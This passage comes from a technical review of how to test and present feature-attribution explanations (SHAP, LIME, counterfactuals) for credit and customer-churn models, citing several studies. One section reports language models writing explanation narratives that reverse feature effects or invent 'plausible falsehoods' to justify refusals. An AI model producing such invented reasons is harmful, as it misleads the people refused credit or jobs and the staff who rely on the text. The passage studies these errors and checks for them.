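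Such changes were widespread across the four datasets, and explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. The top features could change even when the numerical distance between two sets of scores was small, so it is better to compare the lists that staff will see. The team could not fully control KernelSHAP's random choice of subsets, so some of this variation was sampling error rather than an effect of the background.

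Summarising the background data as a few cluster centres reduced the variation between runs, but the resulting scores could differ sharply from those based on all the training data. Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate, since a program that printed the same three features every time would be perfectly stable. Using more rows of background data is a better way to reduce the variation, though it takes longer. With 100 rows, explaining 9,000 cases from one credit dataset took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so a lender might run this test on a hundred or so cases.

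Another stability test makes very small changes to the case itself. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, measure stability by taking 30 nearby points and finding the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the inputs. A high value doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is faulty, because the model's output may change sharply near that case. Zhu and colleagues also suggest withholding explanations for cases where the model has seen too little similar data.

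### Equally accurate models

An explanation can be correct for one model and still depend on an arbitrary choice between models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP feature rankings on test cases where all five models predicted the same class. The rank correlation between two models was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. The two models differed on at least one of the top three features in 76.8 per cent of the comparisons.

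When the models predicted income from census data, the main reasons given for the boosted trees' predictions were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation. For the logistic regression, they were education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana points out that a fairness audit might therefore flag sex under one model and miss it under the other.

The paper's term "prediction-equivalent" overstates how closely the paired models agreed. They predicted the same class, but one could have put the probability at 0.51 and the other at 0.99, and different probabilities can have different explanations. The logistic regression was also less accurate on average, at 79 per cent compared with about 82 per cent for the tree ensembles. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so part of the difference between their explanations may come from the explainers.

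A follow-up experiment found a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 between boosted-tree models trained on the same data with different seeds. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that the type of model causes the disagreement. But XGBoost, the tree software used in the experiment, makes no random choices during training at its default settings. The two models were probably identical, so their agreement is weak evidence for this claim. A lender running this test should resample its training rows as well as change the seed. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more on small datasets, while changing the background mattered more on large ones.

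Thackshanaramana uses the test to give each case a reliability score, the average rank correlation over all pairs of models. When the score for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when the score was below 0.5. The thresholds come from these 24 datasets and have no statistical guarantee.

A low score doesn't make the explanation of the deployed model wrong. The lender used that model and still needs to know which inputs affected its output.

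### A second explainer

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features came top, the order of those features and the signs of their scores. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores weren't comparable between methods.

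Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. For example, suppose two explanations each rank five features. The first ranks debt highest, followed by income, age, job tenure and postcode, with debt and age raising the risk and income lowering it. The second swaps income and age in the ranking and has age lowering the risk.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top-three features that appear in both lists | 3 of 3 |
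| Rank agreement | Those in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over chosen features, here all five | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of chosen features that both explanations put in the same order | 9 of 10 |

The same two explanations can agree completely on one measure and by a third on another. Measured agreement also depends on the number of features. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists share 71 per cent of their features on average.

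They tested six methods on tabular data, text and images, using enough samples that adding more would not have changed the scores much. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has twenty features. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed. This is unsurprising, because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure a slope, while the other two methods also take account of how far a feature is from zero or a baseline.

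In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They picked KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient times the input in 7 per cent. Common reasons, none of which involved testing the model, were a method's theory or publication date (33 per cent), a match with the person's intuition (32 per cent), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tables (23 per cent).

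In the paper, 86 per cent of practitioners used arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements, but this figure is based on only 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two would measure faithfulness.

*GRANITE* (2026) attributes these conflicts to differences in how methods share out interactions and treat correlated features. Its remedy is to divide the data into regions where those differences have little effect. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explainers describe the same features and the same output, since one may explain a probability and the other its log odds. The next steps are to compare the explainers' baselines and rules for absent features, then to measure each explainer's sampling error with a larger run. Only disagreement that remains after these checks is worth reporting.

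When SHAP and LIME rank features differently, averaging their rankings does not resolve the conflict. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The study concludes that averaging the two rankings would not produce a consensus. Agreement between explainers doesn't prove they are accurate, because both can make the same mistake.

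### Randomising the model

An explanation that describes what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels with the highest scores. In one experiment, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

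Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, gave almost the same maps for random weights as for trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. Results for integrated gradients were mixed. After several layers had been randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. But when the ranking included the signs of the scores, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost immediately.

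Whether guided backpropagation passes the randomisation check depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different for a random network, so it passed. Sarpong and Commey treat randomisation as a necessary but not sufficient check, since an explainer can pass it and still be uninformative.

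For a credit model, shuffling the outcomes is the easier version of the test, because tree ensembles have no layers of weights to replace. SHAP and LIME calculate their scores from the model's outputs, so they should normally pass. The test is still worth running because it can catch practical mistakes, such as calculating scores from last month's model. Signed scores are safer to compare than absolute ones. In a linear model, the size of a marginal SHAP score grows with the feature's distance from its average, so an applicant with an extreme income can get a large absolute income score from both the real model and the one trained on shuffled outcomes.

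### Planting a known effect

The most direct test is to explain a model for which the correct scores are known. A lender can make one by adding an artificial column $z$ to its data, filled in by coin tosses, and wrapping the deployed model $f$ in a formula:

$$f'(x,z)=f(x)+0.10\,z.$$

Here $z$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If half the background rows are heads, the additivity and dummy axioms imply that the column's marginal Shapley value is exactly +0.05 for heads and −0.05 for tails, and that every other feature keeps its old score. A second column of coin tosses that the formula ignores should score zero.

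A harder test is to add the 0.10 only when the coin is heads and the applicant's income is low. If half the background applicants have low incomes, the coin's score should be 0.0375 for a low-income applicant with heads. If the score is off by more than the sampling error, something is wrong with the explainer or its settings.

Researchers can instead plant the effect in the training data. This tests the whole process, but the results are harder to interpret because the model might not learn the effect. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text classifiers in which researchers insert a tell-tale word, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and only then check whether the explainer ranks it near the top.

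In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) built a larger benchmark on this principle, with three artificial tasks. Each task had 20 features, 14 or 15 of them pure noise. The table shows the share of attribution given to noise features, where lower is better. The last row gives the share for a method that scored every feature equally.

| Method | Linear task | Sparse non-linear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
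| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's own) | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| LIME | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| Equal scores | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

LIME did well on the linear task, where a straight line is the right description, and much worse on the others. Katakam's method scored best on most measures, but the benchmark has the same weakness as the Bank of England staff's simulation, because it compares scores with the process that generated the data rather than with the model. On the two harder tasks, the neural networks classified every training case correctly but only about 85 per cent of new ones. They had memorised errors in the training labels and may have used the noise features to do so. If they did, the benchmark would penalise an explainer for correctly reporting that those features mattered to the model.

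### Deletion and insertion tests

Real data rarely comes with correct scores to compare against, so researchers often check whether high-scoring features affect the output. A deletion test replaces the features of one case in order, starting with the highest score, and plots the prediction after each step. If the ranking is good, the prediction should fall faster than with a random order. An insertion test starts from a baseline and restores the features in the same order, so the prediction should rise quickly. The area under either curve summarises the result.

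These tests have to replace a deleted feature with some other value, and the result depends on which value they use. Model A predicts 0.50 for the customer who logged in 30 days ago. Replacing the 30 with 0 lowers the prediction to 0.10, while replacing it with 40 raises it to 0.60. Replacing features one at a time can also create impossible combinations, so the prediction may fall only because the model is reacting to strange inputs. A test that uses the same replacements as one of the explainers gives that explainer an advantage.

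ROAR ("remove and retrain") deals with the strange inputs by training a new model after each round of removal. If accuracy falls quickly, the removed features were important. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and the result applies to a global ranking rather than the explanation of one case. The new model can also use correlated features to make up for the lost ones. When Katakam removed the top 5 to 10 per cent of features from census data, accuracy rose from 81.5 to about 82 per cent for four of the five methods.

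No method was clearly best in Katakam's ROAR tests on the census data and a credit-card default dataset. The area under the accuracy curve ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on the census data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit-card data. Integrated gradients did best on the census data and LIME on the credit-card data, while Katakam's own method came last and third respectively. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier evidence that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure often ranks last on another. A lender gains little from a general ranking of explainers and should test them on its own model, using the changes its staff care about.

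A developer can also build a model to mislead explainers, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on attribution scores alone.

### What to report

Someone reading a chart of scores can't tell which of these tests the scores have passed. Sarpong and Commey illustrate their ten-item reporting checklist with an invented credit model explained by TreeSHAP:

| Item | Entry for the credit model |
|---|---|
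| 1. Model and the output explained | Boosted trees; one applicant's probability of default |
| 2. What counts as a feature | The 14 columns of the table |
| 3. Baseline or background data | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| 4. Treatment of absent features | Marginal sampling |
| 5. Path or sampling design | TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
| 6. Axioms met and not met | All the usual Shapley axioms |
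| 7. Approximation error, seeds and uncertainty | None, because the calculation is exact |
| 8. Randomisation check | Passed; little similarity to scores from a randomised model |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability measures | Infidelity of 0.012 under small random changes |
| 10. Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores imply and the change that actually occurs.

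The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and the example shows that a report can easily look complete while leaving things out. The entry for item 7 gives no sampling error, although the 1,000 background rows are a sample and another 1,000 would give slightly different scores. Item 9 requires measures of both stability and faithfulness, but the entry gives only faithfulness. None of the ten items covers whether an equally accurate model would produce the same reasons, so a lender that adopts the checklist should add an eleventh that does.

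## Presenting scores to business staff

Scores that pass all these tests can still mislead the people who receive them. Business staff usually see the scores as a bar chart with one bar per feature, pointing right if the feature raised the prediction and left if it lowered it. For the customer with a 0.70 chance of leaving, the chart has a bar of +0.30 for time since login and one of +0.20 for support calls.

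### Reading a SHAP bar chart

The bars start from the background average of 0.20, which SHAP software calls the base value. A reader who doesn't know this may think the bars account for the whole 0.70.

The units also need a label. The bars above are in probabilities, but SHAP charts for boosted trees usually show log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of leaving to the chance of staying. The same customer's scores are 1.34 and 0.90 when calculated in log odds against a fixed baseline. The effect of a 0.90 score on the probability depends on the starting point, so it can't be read as 90 percentage points. Adding 0.90 to the log odds raises a 20 per cent chance of leaving to 38 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance only to 98 per cent.

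A positive sign means the feature raised the model's output, which is unfavourable if the output is the chance of default but favourable if it is the chance of repayment. SHAP's standard plots colour positive scores red in both cases.

The easiest mistake is to read a score as a coefficient. Suppose a simpler customer-loss model adds 0.05 to the prediction for every support call, and the average customer has made two calls. A customer with six calls scores 0.05 × (6 − 2) = +0.20, while a customer with one call scores −0.05. A manager used to regression tables sees the −0.05 and concludes that support calls help to keep customers. But every extra call raises the prediction, and the score is negative only because this customer has called less than average. Another manager might read the +0.20 as the effect of one more call, which is four times the true effect. Printing "1 call (average 2)"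 beside the bar would make both mistakes less likely.

### What data scientists made of the charts

Data scientists also struggle with these charts. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then planted those problems in census data on income and watched eleven other data scientists look for them. For instance, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the charts. Five participants used SHAP with a boosted-tree model. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so people can read it directly.

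On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the spike. One GAM user who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Several trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available and widely used.

The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the score axis of a local chart represented, and another 16.4 per cent were partly right. A further 23.4 per cent repeated the axis title, and 54.6 per cent did not understand the chart at all. Many of this last group mistook the scores for the model's predictions. The figures combine SHAP and GAM users, and some of the people who copied the axis title may have been in a hurry. But SHAP users did worse than GAM users on multiple-choice questions with known answers,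 which suggests a real difficulty with the SHAP charts.

Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the feature names for 97 of the respondents, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than other respondents did, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model. Few people in either group expressed suspicion. One respondent who saw a rearranged SHAP chart wrote a story to fit it, in which education, marriage and race together explained a high income. Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. None of the respondents faced the consequences of deploying it, so the survey may exaggerate how readily people would do so at work.

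*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis at the Dutch bank ING, repeated the observation study with ten data scientists and a credit dataset. Participants again had trouble with axes and scales, but were much more cautious than those in the original study. Nine of the ten noticed a planted spike, none based their trust on a tool's popularity, and their average willingness to deploy the model was 2.85 out of 7. The most common fault, found in five people, was noticing something odd and not following it up. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the confusion about charts is more general than the excessive trust.

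Asking people whether they understand a chart is a poor way to find out. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, fifteen of twenty participants found one case easier than another, apparently because they had got used to the charts, but none of the fifteen answered the questions about that easier-seeming case correctly. That case was also closer to the decision boundary, where participants' comprehension of SHAP was significantly worse. A company should therefore test its staff with questions that have right answers, such as whether one more support call would raise or lower the prediction, and include some borderline cases.

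### A finance team that wanted coefficients

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed twenty finance professionals between April and November 2025 for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026). One was a developer who had worked on a bank's credit-scoring model that used unconventional features such as app logins and cash-machine use. The developer recalled showing SHAP plots to the business team, which was used to regression coefficients, and said "The business would not understand it". The developer ended up sorting the effects by hand into linear, inverse and complex ones, which matched the way the team already thought.

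These labels show the team roughly how the prediction changes as a feature increases, as a coefficient would have. A chart of one applicant's scores doesn't show that. The label "complex" would suit a feature like time since login in the earlier model A, where the prediction rises until day 40 and has fallen again by day 90. But the labels describe the model as a whole, so a loan officer would still need the scores to see what mattered for a particular applicant.

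The plots were a mismatch, which *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) defines as an explanation in a form that the reader doesn't want. The paper distinguishes this from a counterintuitive explanation, whose content contradicts what an expert believes. The same credit model also produced a counterintuitive explanation, in which having a personal loan but no credit card was unexpectedly a negative predictor. Better wording can fix a mismatch, but when a score is counterintuitive, someone has to find out whether the model or the expert is wrong.

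Evite and colleagues also asked the interviewees to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their ranking. They conclude that accuracy and compliance are prerequisites, since a system that lacks either is a liability however clear its explanations are. Cost and speed mostly limit what is practical. Once a system is accurate and compliant, ease of understanding determines whether people adopt it. The developer with the SHAP plots thought that "no one will consume" work that its makers can't communicate.

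The team found its interviewees through its research network, social media and referrals. Most worked for European institutions, where regulation is comparatively strict. The researchers did not analyse the rankings statistically and do not claim that the results generalise. They also note that interviewees may leave out failures such as abandoned projects. The story about the SHAP plots comes only from the developer, because nobody else from that bank took part, though a manager at an AI vendor agreed that SHAP wasn't intuitive enough for users.

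### Goodwill payments at BMW

Staff at BMW preferred explanations in words over charts. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) studied goodwill requests at the company, in which a dealer asks BMW to help pay for a repair that the warranty doesn't cover. A model recommends the share BMW should pay, in steps of 10 per cent, and a human assessor decides.

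In a first survey, 36 staff rated several types of explanation from written descriptions. Local feature importance scored slightly higher than the others. Developers and business specialists strongly agreed that it would be useful, and the assessors agreed. But the median answer for every other type was also "agree", and Haas and colleagues suspect that many respondents had not understood the differences between the types.

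The second survey showed 23 staff four presentations of SHAP scores:

- a list of the main features for and against a higher payment;
- a fuller text that also compared the model's recommendation with the dealer's request;
- a force plot, in which red and blue arrows push the prediction up and down from the base value;
- a decision plot, in which a line moves left or right with each feature, next to a written description of the features.

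The fuller text won, with about half of all the votes and nearly two thirds of the assessors'. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its overall share ran from 31 to 69 per cent, above the 25 per cent expected from random choice. Haas and colleagues suggest that text feels natural to people without technical training, even though it gives only the order of the features, not the size of their scores. However, staff may have liked the winning text as much for its comparison with the dealer's request, the figure an assessor has to accept or reduce, as for its words.

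A text that relies on the order of features should name only a few of them. In tests, tiny changes to a case, such as a difference of 100 kilometres in mileage or a month in the car's age, altered the top two features in at most 4 per cent of cases, the top three in 12 to 18 per cent, and the top five in about half.

Staff agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, that they would follow the recommendation because of the explanation, and that they could work faster. These are opinions, and the study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. That would be hard to measure, because the model learned from past decisions and nobody knows which payments would have been best for BMW. An assessor who follows a recommendation because it comes with an explanation may also follow a bad one, and Haas and colleagues warn about over-reliance. They also think that involving staff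 in the design helped to win them over, so the extra trust may not be due to the explanations alone. BMW funded the study and employed two of its authors.

### Charts, groups and fixed text

| Format | What the reader gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | The sign and size of each score | Readers take scores for coefficients or misread the units |
| Grouped features | One score for each theme, such as product use | Scores of opposite sign cancel out within a group |
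| Fixed text template | Standard sentences that a program fills in | The wording doesn't fit an unusual case |
| Language-model narrative | A fluent account written for each case | The text reverses an effect or invents a reason |

Grouping features makes a chart with thirty bars readable. But suppose time since login scores +0.30 and heavy use of the mobile app scores −0.25. A single "product use" bar would show +0.05, and the agent would miss the two most important facts about the customer. A chart that lets the agent expand each bar into its separate scores avoids this.

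A template for the customer-loss model might produce: "Predicted chance of leaving: 70 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the average customer. Main reasons: 60 days since last login (+30 points), six support calls (+20 points)." This gives the reference point, units and signs, and because a program copies the numbers, it can't reverse an effect unless the code has a mistake. LinkedIn's narrative tool for sales staff also uses templates. The difficulty is writing phrases that suit every case. If the template turns any positive score for support calls into "many support calls", it will be wrong whenever a customer with few calls gets a positive score.

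None of these studies compared all four formats, so the choice depends on what readers need and how well the company can check the result. A short template with the chart one click away is a sensible default for staff who handle many similar cases.

### Narratives written by language models

Some companies now have a language model turn the scores into a written explanation. One of the people Evite and colleagues interviewed used language models to make Shapley values "more humanly understandable", and another stressed that someone has to keep checking the output by hand.

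Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often explanations written by language models depart from the scores they describe. They trained models on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and from each dataset picked 100 people who would get an unfavourable decision. Five language models received each person's details and three highest SHAP scores, and wrote an explanation. A sixth model extracted the claims so that the researchers could compare them with the originals. In a manual check of 100 narratives, its extraction was entirely correct for 94.

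| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of features correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

These percentages are per feature, and each narrative covers three. If errors were independent, about 4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives would get at least one direction wrong, compared with 64 per cent of GPT-4o mini's. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would make the true shares lower. Accuracy broadly rose with the price of the model, so a company that picks a small model to save money takes on a much higher risk of errors.

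In 86 per cent of the direction errors, the narrative presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the typical error a "plausible falsehood". For a third of the students, all three leading features pointed towards passing, and two of the language models generated false weaknesses to justify the decision. Narratives for students who had never failed a class described past difficulties in their records. A reader who had not seen the scores would have no reason to doubt such a sentence.

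The errors also affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, having one to five years' experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had that much experience, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men. Hiding people's sex from the language model doesn't solve this, since the error comes from the experience figure. The two most accurate models showed no such gaps. However, in 38 per cent of the law-school rejections it explained for non-white applicants, and 12 per cent of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and gender had played no part. Under the 250-word limit, narratives with this statement included less about the applicant's other features.

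A company can check every narrative automatically before anyone reads it. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 narratives by a DeepSeek model, deliberately taken from the worst of four runs. Each covered four features, and 31 contained an error in a value, direction or rank. In their system, a language model extracts these claims from the text, a simple program compares them with the SHAP table, and the writing model gets a list of errors to correct. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 both extracting the claims and rewriting the narratives, the system counted 30 faulty narratives in the original set. That number fell to 6 after one rewrite and 3 after a second.

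The same checker guided the rewrites and counted the remaining errors, so the final figure depends on its reliability. It sometimes reported errors in correct narratives. He and Martens did not look for errors it missed, relying on an earlier study that had found none. The checker also accepts vague values such as "many" and doesn't test the reasons the text gives for an effect. For example, GPT-4o mini reversed the effect of work experience and explained it by writing that experience "correlates with stability and commitment". A table of SHAP scores can't support or refute that explanation. The narratives are meant to link features to decisions through cause and effect, which the scores don't establish, so a narrative can pass the check with an invented cause.

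It is safer to have a program set the features, values, directions and order, and to tell the language model not to add reasons. The check should run on the final wording, because polishing can introduce new errors. When He and Martens added another language model to make the text flow better, the order of the features became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

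## Going from a score to an action

An agent who reads the chart correctly still has to decide what to do about the customer. The scores explain a prediction, but they don't show whether a feature affected the company's decision, whether changing that feature would change what the customer does, or whether an offer would help this customer enough to cover its cost.

### From a prediction to a decision

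The company phones the customer in the running example if the prediction, 0.70, is above its threshold. Moving the threshold changes the features' effect on the decision but leaves their scores the same. The table gives, in brackets, the prediction after resetting each feature to its baseline value.

| Threshold | Without support calls (0.40) | Without time since login (0.30) | Without both (0.20) | Smallest change that alters the decision |
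|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Still phones | Still phones | Doesn't phone | Both features together |
| 0.35 | Still phones | Doesn't phone | Doesn't phone | Time since login |
| 0.50 | Doesn't phone | Doesn't phone | Doesn't phone | Either feature alone |

The last column lists what Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, call counterfactual explanations. Write $C$ for the decision rule and $x_{E}$ for the case $x$ with the features in the set $E$ reset to reference values. Then $E$ explains the decision if

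$$C(x_E)\neq C(x)\quad\text{and}\quad C(x_{E'})=C(x)\ \text{ for every smaller set } E'\subsetneq E.$$

A set of features explains a decision only if resetting all of them changes the decision and resetting only some of them does not. At a threshold of 0.35, resetting both features cancels the phone call, but the pair is not an explanation because resetting time since login alone also cancels it.

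A feature can get a large score and still have no effect on the decision. In one of the paper's examples, the output is $A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$ for three yes/no features, and the decision is yes if the output is at least 1. With all three features on, the output is 22 and $A_3$ has the largest Shapley value, 10 against 6 for each of the others. But $A_3$ changes the output only when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is on, and either of those is enough to make the decision yes without $A_3$.

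One could compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting a phone call as 1 and no call as 0. In the customer-loss example, each feature then scores one half at thresholds of both 0.25 and 0.50, although reversing the decision requires changing both features at 0.25 and only one at 0.50. A score of zero is no safer to rely on for decisions than for predictions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example in which a feature scores zero although switching it off would change the decision.

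Realistic data can also produce identical scores for decisions that take different changes to reverse. The team simulated a lender using 71,938 three-year Lending Club loans at 13 per cent interest. A logistic regression estimated each applicant's chance of default from twelve features, and the lender refused anyone above 23 per cent. For one refused applicant, the team considered only loan amount and income, and found that resetting either to its average would have secured the loan. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes. SHAP, applied to the decision, gave each feature a score of 0.5 in both cases.

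A chart that explains one model is harder to use when a decision combines several. In another simulation, a charity multiplied each household's predicted chance of donating by the predicted amount, then wrote to the top 5 per cent of households. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP score in the model that predicted the amount, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write.

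Counterfactual explanations depend on reference values just as attributions do. Fernández-Loría and colleagues repeated the lending analysis using the values they would expect for similar approved applicants as the reference. They estimated these values by regressing each feature on the other eleven. Loan amount disappeared from the explanations for all four refused applicants they examined, and income became the main reason. They took this to mean that the loan amounts were normal for similar approved applicants. But the monthly instalment was among the eleven predictors, and it practically determines the loan amount when every loan has the same interest rate and term. Almost any loan amount would therefore have been close to the predicted value and appeared normal.

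### Finding a change that someone can make

"Your loan would be approved if it were of average size" explains a refusal without being very good advice, since a smaller reduction might be enough. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest sufficient change. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

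$$\min_{x'\in F}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad h(x')\neq h(x).$$

Here $h$ gives the model's decision, $F$ contains the inputs that the search may consider, and $d$ measures the effort of getting from $x$ to $x'$. Most of the difficulty is in choosing $F$ and $d$. If $F$ allows any combination of values, the search may return a loan that nobody offers.

Recourse is a change that the affected person can make to get a different decision. For linear models, Vidal and Ferry describe a method that fixes some features, lets others move in only one direction and scores each change by difficulty. Age can't fall, for instance, and paying off a credit card may be easier than raising one's income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues account for preferences similarly, by searching first for the changes that move the prediction most relative to their difficulty. One objection to counterfactual explanations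 is that a single decision can have too many of them, but a lender can use these scores to rank them and show the easiest few.

Common search methods adjust the inputs step by step, following the model's gradient. According to Vidal and Ferry, they can suggest changes much larger than necessary or miss a feasible change that exists. Exact methods encode the model and the permitted changes as constraints in an optimisation program, which makes it possible to prove that no smaller change would work. They suit tree ensembles well, although large models still take a lot of computation.

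A change proven to be the smallest can still be unrealistic, because features affect one another. Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and two for every year in the current job, and approves applicants with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has been in the same job for six years has 52. The search finds that earning £8,000 more would be enough. But if the applicant takes a new job at £48,000, the years in the job return to zero and the total falls to 48. To avoid such results, the search has to include the side effects of each action. It also has to allow for the possibility that the lender will replace the model before the applicant reapplies.

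If the applicant reaches 60 points, the lender learns only that its rule now approves the loan, not whether the applicant has become more likely to repay. Fernández-Loría and colleagues caution that explanations of a system's decisions needn't reveal anything about causes outside that system.

### From the model to the world

Support calls can predict that customers will leave without causing it. Suppose half of a broadband company's customers have an unresolved fault, which makes them more likely to call and to leave, and that the calls themselves have no effect on whether they leave.

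| Customers | Share of all customers | Chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, many calls | 40% | 40% |
| Fault, few calls | 10% | 40% |
| No fault, many calls | 10% | 10% |
| No fault, few calls | 40% | 10% |

A model that uses only the number of calls correctly predicts a 0.34 chance of leaving for customers who call a lot and 0.16 for the rest. The average is 0.25, so making many calls has an exact Shapley value of +0.09. A manager sees this and takes the phone number off the website, so everyone now makes few calls. The average prediction falls to 0.16, but 25 per cent of customers still leave. Repairing the faults would have reduced that to 10 per cent.

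This is confounding, because the fault causes both the calls and the departures. The company recorded the number of calls but not the fault, so the number of calls serves as a proxy for it. Proxies are fine for prediction and are often the best data a company has, but they are poor targets for action because changing the proxy can leave the cause unchanged. A better explainer wouldn't help here, since the model's data has no column for faults.

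Retention data contains many features that predict whether customers will leave but may not cause them to. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2018) points out that demographic variables may predict who leaves but rarely cause anyone to. Heavy users tend to stay, but perhaps only because satisfied people both use the service more and stay longer. If so, nudging people to use it more would not keep them longer. Customers whose friends have left are also more likely to leave. They may be following their friends, they may simply resemble them, or a rival may have advertised in their area. Retaining one customer would help to keep the others only if customers follow their friends.

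Some real causes of churn are outside a company's control, such as a gym member moving abroad. Braun and Schweidel (2011), in *Modeling Customer Lifetimes with Multiple Causes of Churn*, jointly model when and why customers leave, so that a company can separate the reasons it can influence, such as service problems, from those it can't. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues report that this can make retention campaigns more profitable. The method requires a record of why customers left, which a table of predictors and outcomes doesn't contain.

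Local scores can still suggest what to try. The same review describes two hypothetical phone customers at high risk, one with a two-year-old handset and the other with large charges for exceeding a monthly allowance. It suggests offering the first a new phone and calling the second about a cheaper plan. Both ideas are sensible but need testing.

### From risk to uplift

Suppose a retention offer costs a company 10, and keeping a customer is worth 200. Customer A is much more likely to leave than customer B, but the offer would barely change A's chance of leaving.

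| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving without the offer | 70% | 40% |
| Chance of leaving with the offer | 68% | 25% |
| Uplift | 2 points | 15 points |
| Expected value of the uplift | 4 | 30 |
| Cost of the offer | 10 | 10 |
| Expected gain | −6 | +20 |

The uplift is the difference the offer makes, and the expected gain for a customer with features $x$ is

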